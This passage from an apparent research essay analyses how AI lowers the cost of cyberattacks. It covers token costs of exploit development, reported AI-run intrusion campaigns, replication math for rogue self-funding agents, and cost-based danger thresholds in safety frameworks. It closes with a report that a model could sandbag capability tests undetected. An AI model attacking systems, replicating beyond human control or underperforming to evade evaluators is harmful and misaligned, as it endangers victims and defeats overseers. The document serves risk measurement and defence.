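An AI agent that studies each victim uses tokens on each one, so the cost of targeted attacks still rises in proportion to the number of victims, and they don't become scalable in this sense. But the work on one victim may cost a few dollars of tokens instead of thousands of dollars of expert time. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that attackers could then tailor attacks to very large numbers of people. They also expect attackers to target software with few users. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less, so attackers have mostly left programs with few users alone. These programs probably contain many flaws that are easy to find, because nobody had a reason to look for them.

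To test this, Carlini and colleagues spent $270 having Claude 3.7 Sonnet examine 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. The model reported flaws in 54 extensions, and the researchers confirmed 19, three of them serious. That is $90 per serious flaw, so to break even on an extension with 1,000 users, an attacker would need to make at least 9 cents from each user.

The researchers still thought the search was unprofitable, noting that a comparable flaw at a company with millions of users earns an average bounty of only $501. The $90 leaves out their own work. If checking each report took half an hour at $150 an hour, the 54 reports would add $4,050 and raise the cost to $1,440 per serious flaw. The cost of checking has probably fallen most since then, because newer models can often build working exploits to confirm their findings, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet couldn't do.

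### Finding the victims who pay

An attacker usually can't see in advance which targets will be profitable. Herley treats this as a problem of telling two groups apart. Let d be the share of targets that would be profitable and T the share of attacks that have to succeed for the attacker to break even. The attacker looks for some visible sign of a good target. When d is small, the attack pays only if

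(share of good targets with the sign) / (share of bad targets with the sign) ≥ T/d

If one target in 10,000 is good and one attack in 20 has to succeed for the attacker to break even, the sign used to pick targets must be about 500 times as common among good targets as among bad ones. For comparison, a positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times as common among women with breast cancer as among those without it. Many technically possible attacks therefore lose money.

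Cheaper attempts reduce T. If each attack costs a tenth as much, one success in 200 is enough, and the required ratio falls from 500 to 50, which is still more than a mammogram achieves. Another tenfold fall in cost lowers the ratio to 5, which a fairly crude filter could meet. A steady decline in costs might change little for some time and then quickly make a whole type of attack profitable.

Herley suggests that defenders lower the share of good targets by creating phantom accounts that look promising but only waste an attacker's effort.

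### When tokens limit the supply of exploits

Sean Heelan, in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, argues that a group's ability to develop exploits and break into networks will soon depend on how many tokens it can use, not on how many hackers it employs. He names two conditions for a task to reach that point:

- An agent can search for a solution without human help, and covers more possibilities as it spends more tokens.
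- An accurate and fast automatic check can confirm that a solution works.

Exploit development meets both conditions well. An attacker can copy the software, let an agent experiment on the copy, and run each exploit to see whether it works.

Heelan tested the idea with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript code. The agents built over 40 different exploits across six scenarios with varying protections. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four. Most solutions took less than an hour, and an attempt that used the full limit of 30 million tokens cost about $30 with Opus 4.5.

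On the hardest scenario, GPT-5.2 needed 50 million tokens, a little over three hours and about $50. Heelan ran four agents at once, so he estimates the true cost at close to $150. An expert paid $150 an hour would have to finish within an hour to match that cost.

The claim is about a change in what limits output. Five experts who each need two weeks per exploit can produce 130 a year. If AI could produce exploits for $150 each, $1 million would buy more than 6,600, provided there were enough flaws to exploit.

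Heelan cautions that QuickJS is at least ten times smaller and simpler than the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox. He could not say whether agents would be able to write exploits for those engines. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on *ExploitBench* suggests that agents can now do so for Chrome's, at least using flaws that developers have already fixed.

Heelan's argument is weaker for work inside a victim's network. An agent can fail a thousand times on its own copy of a program and lose only the tokens it used, but one wrong action in a live network can alert the defenders and end the attack, and spending more tokens won't give it another try. Heelan suggests watching whether companies can sell agents that run other companies' production systems unaided, because one bad mistake can also do serious harm in that job. The Zero Energy results are evidence that agents can carry out long intrusions,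 but the network had no security team, so the results don't show whether agents can do this without alerting defenders.

### What stays scarce

Cheap exploits reduce only part of an attack's cost. If technical work makes up a share a of the total and AI makes it k times cheaper, the total falls by a factor of

1 / (1 − a + a/k)

For a $5,000 attack in which technical work makes up 90% of the cost, the results are:

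| Technical work becomes | Technical work | Everything else | Total | Fall in total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cheaper | $4,500 | $500 | $5,000 | – |
| 10 times cheaper | $450 | $500 | $950 | 5.3 times |
| 100 times cheaper | $45 | $500 | $545 | 9.2 times |
| Free | $0 | $500 | $500 | 10 times |

So even free technical work can't reduce the total cost by more than a factor of ten, and if technical work is only half the cost, the limit is a factor of two. If technical costs fell tenfold, the 10,000 targets worth $1,000 in the earlier example would each yield only $50. A small extra expense, such as a few minutes of human attention per victim, would make them unprofitable again.

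Turning access into money is often the hardest part. Banks can reverse most transfers, so thieves who steal bank passwords need "money mules" to receive the stolen money and send it on in an irreversible form. A mule is useful only once or twice, so according to Herley, the supply of mules limits this business more than the supply of passwords does. He also cites research from 2011 in which criminals paid $100 to $180 for access to a thousand ordinary computers, or 10 to 18 cents each. At those prices, an attacker who spends even $1 per successful break-in and sells the access loses money.

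These figures are old, and ransomware has made access more valuable since then. It locks a victim's files until they pay, so the attacker doesn't need to find a buyer. AI could also help attackers work out what stolen data is worth. Carlini and colleagues compared ways of finding passwords in half a million old emails from the energy company Enron. Conventional software cost $1.50 and found just over 300. A language model found over 600 but cost $60 to $100, so using it would pay off only if a password was worth more than about 40 cents. Searching the same emails for more personal secrets required a better model and would have cost several thousand dollars. Prices for models of that quality have since fallen a great deal.

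Attackers also need servers and, unless they run an open-weight model, accounts with an AI provider. They can steal some of these resources. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an intruder who broke into an organisation's cloud systems, assembled a group of AI agents and took thousands of login details in under six hours.

The risk of arrest grows with the number of attacks and doesn't fall when token prices do. If each attack independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to an arrest, someone who made 100 attacks would have about a 10% chance of being caught, and someone who made 10,000 would almost certainly be caught. Criminals in countries that don't prosecute them face much less risk, so cheap AI may benefit them most.

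### Campaigns in 2025 and 2026

Between January 11 and February 18, 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker used at least two commercial AI services to break into more than 600 FortiGate devices, which protect the edge of company networks. This was about 15 devices a day. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) reports that the victims were in more than 55 countries. Some organisations had several of the devices, so there were fewer victims than devices.

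The attacker found login pages exposed to the internet and tried commonly reused passwords, without exploiting any flaw in the devices. AWS judges that the attacker was one person or a small group with low to medium skill, and that the same work would previously have needed a larger and more skilled team. When a target was well defended, the attacker moved on to the next, as we would expect when each attempt costs little. They largely failed at anything beyond the simplest methods.

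Despite AI's help, the attacker left plans, victims' data and tools unencrypted on a public server, which let Amazon's investigators study the operation. The attacker had also reached backup systems, a common step before ransomware, but AWS reports no ransom payments. The 600 break-ins are therefore good evidence that access was cheap, but they don't show that the attacker made money.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude in September 2025 to attack about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. If people still had to do the rest, the human labour per attack could have fallen by at most a factor of five to ten.

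Anthropic reports that the agent worked for approximately one to four hours in one stage and two to six hours in another, while a person worked for about two to 10 minutes and five to 20 minutes, respectively. At those ratios, one person could supervise roughly 18 to 30 agents at once. The real number was probably lower, because Claude sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work, and the attackers had to check its claims. Anthropic also banned the accounts it identified within 10 days of starting its investigation. The group wanted information, not money, so a market price for each target would not have limited it.

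A more automated campaign targeted the Taiwanese government in July 2026. The Israeli company Dream found the attackers' files online. According to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government*, the attackers ran up to eight agents at a time in 12 waves over about four days. They broke into 85 employee accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records.

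At $10 an hour, roughly what GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra cost on Zero Energy, eight agents running continuously for four days would cost about $7,700, or about $90 per account. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* reports that the attackers used open-source models, so they may have paid much less.

Dream called the attack "near-autonomous" and described careful human work to adjust and coordinate the agents, so "fully autonomous" overstates the case. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) reports that Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the attacks but described a mix of conventional hacking and AI agents. The detailed figures come from Dream, which declined to share its data with Reuters, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The timing is still worrying for defenders because Taiwan began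 issuing alerts on July 20, and if the waves took place in early July, the agents had probably finished more than a week earlier.

Other agents have failed against ordinary precautions. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* describes a campaign in which an AI chose its own targets. Both of the AI's autonomous attempts failed because the targets required a login. Unit 42, the research group that investigated the campaign, warned that targets with weaker default settings would have been vulnerable.

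### Recorded flaws and exploited flaws

If AI makes exploits cheap, attackers should be using more flaws. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in November that more than 100,000 software flaws had been publicly recorded that year. With six weeks left in the year, that was already more than double the 48,196 that Cisco Talos counted in all of 2025. AI tools account for much of the increase, but *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (Help Net Security, 2026) notes that two organisations also expanded their catalogues and added old records.

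Exploitation has grown more slowly, at least at first. Garrity (2026) works for VulnCheck, a security company that tracks both recorded and exploited flaws. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* reports that the number of newly recorded flaws rose by 45% in the first half of 2026 from the previous six months, while the number newly known to be exploited rose by only 10%, to 495. The ratio of exploited to recorded flaws fell to 1.4%, about half its peak of 2.7% in late 2023. Of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with the help of AI, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. Garrity concludes that the effect of AI has been real but modest.

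In November, the French technology site Clubic reported that VulnCheck's ratio had stayed near 1.4%. Because discovery had sped up, a steady ratio would mean that exploitation had sped up too. If the ratio held for all 100,000 flaws, attackers had begun exploiting about 1,400 of them by mid-November, compared with 495 by the end of June.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which uses a narrower count of exploited flaws, also points to faster growth. The count rose from an average of 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month in 2026, a 71% increase, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). Most of the growth came from flaws that were already public, and Google suggests that AI may be helping attackers analyse fixes and build exploits from them. Heelan expects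 tokens to be the limit on this kind of task, since an attacker can test the exploit on their own computer.

None of these counts can confirm or rule out a rise in attacks on small targets. Evidence of exploitation often appears months or years after a flaw becomes public, so the latest figures are incomplete. More importantly, the counts cover flaws rather than victims, so a flaw counts once whether attackers use it against one company or 10,000. The FortiGate break-ins would not add to the counts at all, because the attacker only guessed passwords. Detecting a rise would require counting victims by size.

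### Defenders' costs fall too

Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws. Help Net Security reports that Mozilla used Claude models to find and fix 271 bugs in one release of Firefox. Google says in a summary of its threat research that its discovery of an exploit may have prevented a planned large-scale attack. Garrity thinks that, for now, access to the best models helps defenders more than attackers.

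Defenders have an advantage of scale in popular software. An attacker pays something for each victim, but one fix protects everyone who installs it. A $10,000 fix costs a tenth of a cent per user for a program with 10 million users, but $10 per user for a program with 1,000, which may have nobody to write the fix. When Carlini and colleagues reported the flaws they found in browser extensions, only one developer replied and fixed the problem. Falling costs could therefore make major browsers safer while leaving small programs more exposed.

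As with attacks, AI can reduce the total cost of defence only so far, because people still have to confirm flaws, coordinate with other organisations and install fixes. Help Net Security describes this human work as the bottleneck. According to data from the security company Synack, reported in Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026), the average time to fix a flaw fell from 63 days in 2024 to 38 in 2025. VulnCheck's median time from a flaw's publication to its known exploitation also fell, from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. In 23% of cases, attackers struck on or before the day of publication.

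Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, expect attackers to benefit more than defenders. They argue that agents can probe thousands of targets at almost no extra cost, so even a very low success rate would be profitable. The measured costs don't support "almost no extra cost" for every kind of attack; the smart-contract scan, for example, had a thin margin. But the argument is convincing for simple attacks on poorly protected targets. Defenders can respond by developing their own attacking agents, as Zhuo and colleagues propose, or by securing the easy targets. Requiring a second proof of identity at login would have stopped much of the FortiGate campaign for far less money than finding new flaws.

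### Agents that pay their own way

An AI agent that escaped human control, or that someone released on purpose, would need computing to keep running. It could sustain itself if its earnings covered its costs:

earnings > computing + other costs

Agents could spend any surplus on copies of themselves. If each agent saves S dollars a day and starting a copy costs K dollars, the number of agents doubles every K/S days.

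Freelance work is one possible source of income. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects, and human judges decide whether the results are at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 met it on 41.3%, compared with about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

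In an invented example, an agent attempts one $200 job a day and gets paid only if its work passes. Each day it spends $30 on computing and $10 on accounts, fees and other expenses. A copy costs $300 to set up.

| Success rate | Average earnings per day | Surplus per day | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $5.00 | −$35.00 | Never |
| 21% | $42.00 | $2.00 | 150 days |
| 41.3% | $82.60 | $42.60 | 7 days |

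Roughly doubling the success rate from 21% to 41.3% raises the surplus 21-fold, because costs absorb nearly all the earnings at the lower rate. One agent would grow to 1,000 in about 70 days at the higher rate and in more than four years at the lower one. Cheaper computing has a similar effect. If computing cost $15 a day instead of $30, an agent with a 21% success rate would have a surplus of $17 a day, and the doubling time would fall from 150 days to 18.

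Growth this fast could not last, because the agents would compete for the same customers. If all available jobs together paid $40,000 a day, at most 1,000 agents could cover daily costs of $40 each. The price of the work would probably also fall. Anyone can legally rent the same model, so customers have little reason to pay $200 for a job that costs $30 in computing. The index also gives agents their projects, while an independent agent would have to find clients, win their trust, pass identity checks and receive payments. If the agent used a closed model, the developer could cut off its access. An open-weight model avoids that problem and is often much cheaper to run.

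METR's 2024 analysis of rogue replication, in which AI agents spread without human control, found no decisive barrier to agents spreading in large numbers. AISI's RepliBench (2025) tested the skills they would need, including obtaining money and computing power, copying a model's files and staying in operation. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded at least half the time on 15 of 20 groups of tasks when given ten tries at each. Models struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running. Those models are now far behind the best ones, so the results are more useful for identifying obstacles than for estimating current ability.

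Large groups of agents already exist, but people pay for them. METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had communicated with one another during a cybersecurity evaluation, and that about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These agents used computing that OpenAI provided. At $10 an hour each, 700 agents would cost $168,000 a day, and a self-funding group would have to earn at least that much.

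Agents that steal computing power don't need to earn money to pay for it. Their numbers depend on how quickly they spread and how quickly defenders remove them. If an agent takes over a new machine every five days but defenders shut it down after an average of three, it makes an average of 0.6 copies before it is removed, and the group dies out. If defenders take ten days, it makes two copies, and the group keeps growing until vulnerable machines run out or defenders respond faster.

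## Using dollars and hours in danger thresholds

AI developers publish safety frameworks that set danger thresholds for their models and list the safeguards each threshold requires. Most thresholds describe what a model can do. Time and money appear mainly in the thresholds for AI research, which address the worry that AI could speed up its own development, and hardly at all in the thresholds for hacking.

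### Where time and cost appear today

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets Critical Capability Levels. The table covers the levels for hacking and AI research.

| Level | What the model must do | Cost | Time |
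|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High cybersecurity | Remove bottlenecks that keep attacks from scaling up | Implied | – |
| OpenAI, Critical cybersecurity | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carry out novel attacks from a general instruction | – | – |
| OpenAI, Critical self-improvement | Outperform human research scientists, or speed up AI progress | – | One fifth of the time needed in 2024 |
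| Google, cyber uplift | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm | – | – |
| Google, research acceleration | Speed up AI progress substantially | – | Faster than historical rates, with no number |
| Google, research automation | Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI | About the same as the team | – |

OpenAI's speed condition requires a generation of model improvement "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", sustained for several months. Its example is the step from o1 to o3, which would take four weeks instead of about 20. The condition measures how fast a whole company makes progress rather than how long one agent takes to complete a task.

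Google's automation level requires "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs", which means a human-relative cost of about 1. An AI that could do all of a team's work at ten times the team's cost would not reach the level. If costs fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year, as Gundlach and colleagues found for fixed benchmark scores, it would do so 12 to 17 months later. The delay is reasonable if the danger comes from getting far more research for the same money. It is harder to justify if good researchers are scarce, because a company might pay ten times as much for teams it can't hire. Google's acceleration level could still apply in this case, since it depends only on the pace of progress.

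Cost also affects which risks OpenAI tracks. One criterion is that the harm was not possible with the tools of 2021, "including at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". A large fall in the price of an attack could therefore justify tracking the risk, but the Critical level for hacking does not include a price.

After the first release of a model, Google considers a full reassessment when a new version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. A price cut on an unchanged model would not meet that condition.

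### How GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. It confirmed this on September 1 and released the model two days later.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra had a perfect score on *ExploitBench* but might have seen the flaws it tests in training. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in the same part of Chrome. Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, used far fewer output tokens, and found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also broke through the protections of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The announcement reports the token savings but no dollar cost or clock time.

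OpenAI acted without a cost estimate as soon as it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all use of the model with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing needed for such monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference computing it covers. Estimating a cost per success would have required many attempts at the hardest tasks, which could have delayed these steps.

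In the same August statement, OpenAI promised to revise the framework to cover training as well as deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adds safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough. It also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. At each stage, OpenAI judges whether the protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access.

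### Why critics doubt the speed threshold

Critics argue that OpenAI's speed condition for self-improvement would be met too late. If the "several months" in the condition means six, then at five times the 2024 pace the company would make 30 months' worth of progress, or about six generations of models, before meeting it. It would also have passed through twofold and threefold speedups without reaching the Critical level. Anthropic has used a doubling of the pace as its own threshold, which would be met earlier.

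OpenAI calls the condition a lagging indicator. The leading indicator is an agent that outperforms human research scientists, but AI could greatly speed up research before reaching that point. The High level should be reached sooner, since it requires only that the model help every researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would. However, the framework requires only security controls at that level.

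The critics also doubt that anyone could measure a fivefold speedup. The framework gives an example of a generational step but no way to tell whether two steps are equivalent. Even the best-measured trend, the time pretraining methods take to double in efficiency, has a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, so a doubling of the pace could go unnoticed. OpenAI would also have to show that AI caused the speedup, since more computing power or more staff could have the same effect.

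The problem remains even with inside access. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the non-profit METR examined confidential evidence of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. Much of the evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusions.

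The critics would rather halt development when an independent body decides that METR's 50% time horizon has reached two months, roughly the time a good researcher needs for a paper at a leading conference. Two months of full-time work is about 335 hours, which is 3.6 doublings from the 27 hours that METR reported in November 2026. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that would take about 13 months. This threshold is much more concrete than a generation of progress, but evaluators would need tasks that take people months, and an agent could reach it while costing far more than a researcher.

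### Loss and other measures for pacing

OpenAI and Anthropic have also debated how to decide when developers should slow down. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes using pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. This loss fell from about 0.99 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the company's recent models.

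Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed limit. It does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to do things like write code and solve science problems. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives the figures that Kaplan compared:

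| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on a general capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable. This is because reinforcement learning can change how often a model succeeds and how many tokens it uses, which also makes loss a poor guide to the price of an attack.

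According to IT之家, Kaplan would combine several measures, including capability scores after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and tracking of how much AI speeds up research. Kaplan also proposes placing outside auditors inside companies and having a waiting period before companies use a new model to develop its successor.

Anthropic has begun to publish some figures of this kind in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers the share of research that AI performs, how well people oversee the company's AI agents and how the company divides its computing. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. But that share could rise without research becoming faster or cheaper, so it can't replace a measure of time or cost.

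### Google DeepMind's price index for attacks

In 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a framework that is the closest thing to a cost threshold for hacking. They argue that the time, expertise and tools required for complex attacks have limited them to well-resourced groups, and that AI could remove this barrier by making the expensive stages cheap. They propose tracking this change by following the cost of a fixed set of attacks, much as governments track inflation by following the price of a fixed basket of goods.

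To choose the basket, they examined more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in attacks and records of real incidents. They selected seven patterns, including phishing, malware and attacks that exploit previously unknown flaws, because these were common, did serious harm and seemed likely to benefit from AI.

They then looked for bottlenecks, the phases that make an attack expensive. Ten security experts at Google each considered two of 13 famous attacks, such as WannaCry and SolarWinds, and estimated how many days a Google security specialist of median skill would need to repeat each phase without AI. When two experts had covered the same attack, each reviewed the other's reasoning and could revise their own estimate. The researchers converted the days to dollars at $500,000 a year and called a phase a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the total resources.

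| Phase | Attacks where it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying the target | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Preparing the tools (weaponization) | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |
| Remote control of the victim's machines | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Carrying out the attacker's goal | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |

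At $500,000 a year, $206,700 pays for about five months of one expert's work. For an attack whose costs are split in these average shares, making tools ten times cheaper to prepare would cut the total cost by about a third. Making the target ten times cheaper to study as well would bring the total cut to about half.

In the last step, evaluators would test a model on each bottleneck. They would record how often it succeeds, how long it takes compared with a person, how much expertise its user needs and how easily it can repeat the task on other targets. They would combine the results into a cost differential score, which rises with how much the model could reduce attackers' costs.

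Rodriguez and colleagues give no formula for the score, but the comparison with inflation suggests one. Let w be the weight of each attack pattern in the basket, with the weights adding up to 1:

cost index = sum of w × (cost with AI / cost without AI)

Suppose a cost index gives phishing a weight of 0.7 and attacks through unknown flaws a weight of 0.3. AI cuts the cost of phishing from $10,000 to $2,000 and the cost of attacks through unknown flaws from $300,000 to $240,000. The index falls from 1 to 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38, so this basket of attacks has become 62% cheaper.

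A fixed basket would understate the change if attackers switched to whatever had become cheapest. If phishing grew to 90% of attacks, the index would be 0.26. Rodriguez and colleagues plan to keep updating the basket, but then a fall in the index could come from new weights instead of lower costs. Statistical offices handle this by pricing the old and new baskets at the same date and linking the two series, and evaluators could do the same.

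The published results are not enough to calculate a score that compares the model's costs with human costs. The team ran Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 challenges, with 30 commands per challenge, and reported only success rates, which were 40% for avoiding detection, 30% for developing malware, 11% for gathering information and 6% for exploiting flaws. The team did not report what the model's attempts cost or how long they took, and its human costs are for historical attacks, not the 50 challenges.

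Success rates can also draw attention to the wrong phase of an attack. The model did best at avoiding detection, which the researchers link mainly to installation and remote control. Together, those two phases made up only about a tenth of the cost of the historical attacks, so even perfect performance in them would have made an average attack only slightly cheaper.

### An indicator on a fixed set of tasks

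A simpler indicator could measure complete attacks instead of phases. Evaluators would choose a fixed set of tasks, such as 20 simulated break-ins, and record these figures for each:

- whether any model succeeds with a high budget, and how often
- the lowest expected cost per success, across all available models and spending limits
- the clock time of a typical successful attempt
- how many hours a skilled person needs, and at what wage.

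They would then count the tasks that each kind of attacker could afford. The spending limits could be $1,000 and $50,000, the maximums of Zhang's two lowest financial tiers.

Counting the tasks a model can solve for under $50,000 each avoids the distortion from averaging costs over solved tasks. If a new model solves four additional, harder tasks for $30,000 each, the average cost might rise, but the count would go up by four.

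The lowest cost should be reported as two figures, one for all models and one for models that attackers can use without a developer's controls. AISI's costs for the cyber range Zero Energy, for example, count only toward the first figure, because the tests ran without OpenAI's usual safeguards.

### A worked trigger

Take one task from this invented set. Three experts completed it in 120 paid hours altogether, so the human reference is 40 hours per success, or $6,000 at $150 an hour. Before testing begins, the evaluators define three warnings:

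- a capability warning, when any model succeeds at least twice, whatever the cost
- a spread warning, when the lowest expected cost per success falls below $3,000
- a speed warning, when a typical successful attempt takes less than 24 hours, the time that likely targets need to respond.

The $3,000 figure is three times the lowest tier's $1,000 limit. Irregular recommends a safety margin but doesn't specify its size, so the factor of three is an assumption.

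The evaluators test the best-value model available at each date, with 20 attempts each time:

| Months since the first test | Cost of an attempt | Successes | Expected cost per success | Human-relative cost | Clock time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2,000 | 0 | At least about $13,000 | At most about 0.45 | – |
| 6 | $2,000 | 2 | $20,000 | 0.3 | 60 hours |
| 14 | $500 | 4 | $2,500 | 2.4 | 30 hours |
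| 20 | $150 | 5 | $600 | 10 | 15 hours |

The capability warning comes at six months, even though the AI would still cost more than three times as much as an expert. The evaluators can then estimate when the spread warning will follow. The AI's cost has to fall from $20,000 to $3,000, a factor of 6.7. That would take about 14 months if costs fell by a factor of 5 per year, 10 months at a factor of 10, and 7 months at a factor of 31, the fastest rate that Gundlach and colleagues found for science questions.

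In the example, the spread warning comes eight months later, when each success costs $2,500. By then the AI is also cheaper than an expert, so criminal groups that already employ experts have a reason to use it. The speed warning comes at 20 months, when an attack takes 15 hours.

Each warning calls for a different response. After the capability warning, a developer can strengthen safeguards, protect the model's files and help software makers fix flaws before release. When the spread warning comes, the cheapest model may be an open-weight one that no developer can withdraw, so the warning has to reach governments and the organisations that small groups could attack. The speed warning is a reason to automate parts of the defence.

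Four successes in 20 attempts are weak evidence for a decision of this size. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 6% to 44%, so the cost per success could be between about $1,100 and $8,700. Another 80 attempts would cost $40,000 and would narrow the range to about $1,700 to $3,900 if the success rate stayed at 20%. A cautious evaluator could skip the extra attempts and issue the warning as soon as the lower end of the range fell below $3,000. At six months the lower end was still about $6,300, so this rule would not have changed the date of the warning.

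Testing at intervals also requires a safety buffer. Google uses alert thresholds to flag models that may reach a danger level before the next assessment. For a threshold in dollars, how fast costs fall determines the size of the buffer. If costs fall tenfold per year and evaluators test every six months, the cost can fall by a factor of 3.2 between tests. The alert for a $3,000 danger level would then have to be about $9,500. If costs fall 31-fold per year, it would have to be about $17,000.

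### Expensive first successes

A price threshold alone would often trigger too late. In the example, a developer that waited for the spread warning would lose eight months, including the time before release when it could still hold the model back. The capability warning avoids this delay because it doesn't depend on cost. OpenAI did something similar with Astra, when "cannot rule out" was enough for it to add new safeguards.

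A capability warning can be triggered only once for each task. GPT-6 Astra had already solved Zero Energy, so GPT-6.2 Astra's success triggered no new warning, even though the median cost and clock time both fell by more than 60%. A developer or government that had already responded to the first result would need these figures to see that the danger was still growing.

Zero Energy is also the best evidence against relying on a gap between the two warnings. OpenAI's models went straight from failing every time to succeeding cheaply and reliably, so under the example's rules both warnings would have come on the same day. An older model might have succeeded earlier with a much larger budget, which is a good reason to include expensive attempts in the test. Otherwise, the remaining delay comes from limits on who can access the models. Open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to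 seven months in AISI's July estimate, so a spread warning based on models without controls might still have given defenders some time.

### Attackers who can pay any price

The price per success hardly affects whether a state can attack. In the expert survey by Rodriguez and colleagues, the average cost of carrying out the attacker's goal falls from $525,000 to $16,500 when they leave out SolarWinds, an espionage campaign they class as the work of a state. These rough figures imply that repeating that phase of SolarWinds alone would cost about $2.6 million. An organisation with that budget could already afford the $20,000 success in the worked example, so the capability warning is the relevant one.

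Cost affects how often a state can attack. With $2.6 million, a state could buy 130 successes at $20,000 each or more than 4,000 at $600 each, if it had enough targets and enough people to use the results. Because a state may get only a few tries at a well-guarded target, the indicator has to include both the lowest price per success and the highest success rate that a large budget can buy.

### Human references that run out

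Human references become more expensive to collect as tasks get longer. Paying three experts for 40 hours each at $150 an hour costs $18,000 per task, or $360,000 for a set of 20. If each expert needed 400 hours per task, the set would cost $3.6 million. Evaluators will probably estimate the longest times instead of measuring them, and for some tasks no person may succeed.

References also become outdated. OpenAI compares research progress with 2024, and its High level for biological weapons compares a model's help with the tools of 2021. Few experts will keep working without AI, so it gets harder to measure how they would have worked in those years. Evaluators could measure the human reference once, when they create the tasks, and keep it fixed. That would preserve the comparison over time, but the reference would no longer reflect what a current expert with AI would cost.

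Evaluators could issue the capability and spread warnings in the example without the human reference, because these warnings compare an attack's success and cost with what attackers can spend. Without the reference, though, evaluators would find it harder to judge whether groups with experts would switch to AI.

### Models that underperform and prices that developers control

A model might do worse in a test than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag undetected when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. This result comes largely from tests where they told it to do so, and in other tests Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions. The finding is therefore evidence that a model could distort a dangerous-capability test, not that Astra has done so on its own initiative.

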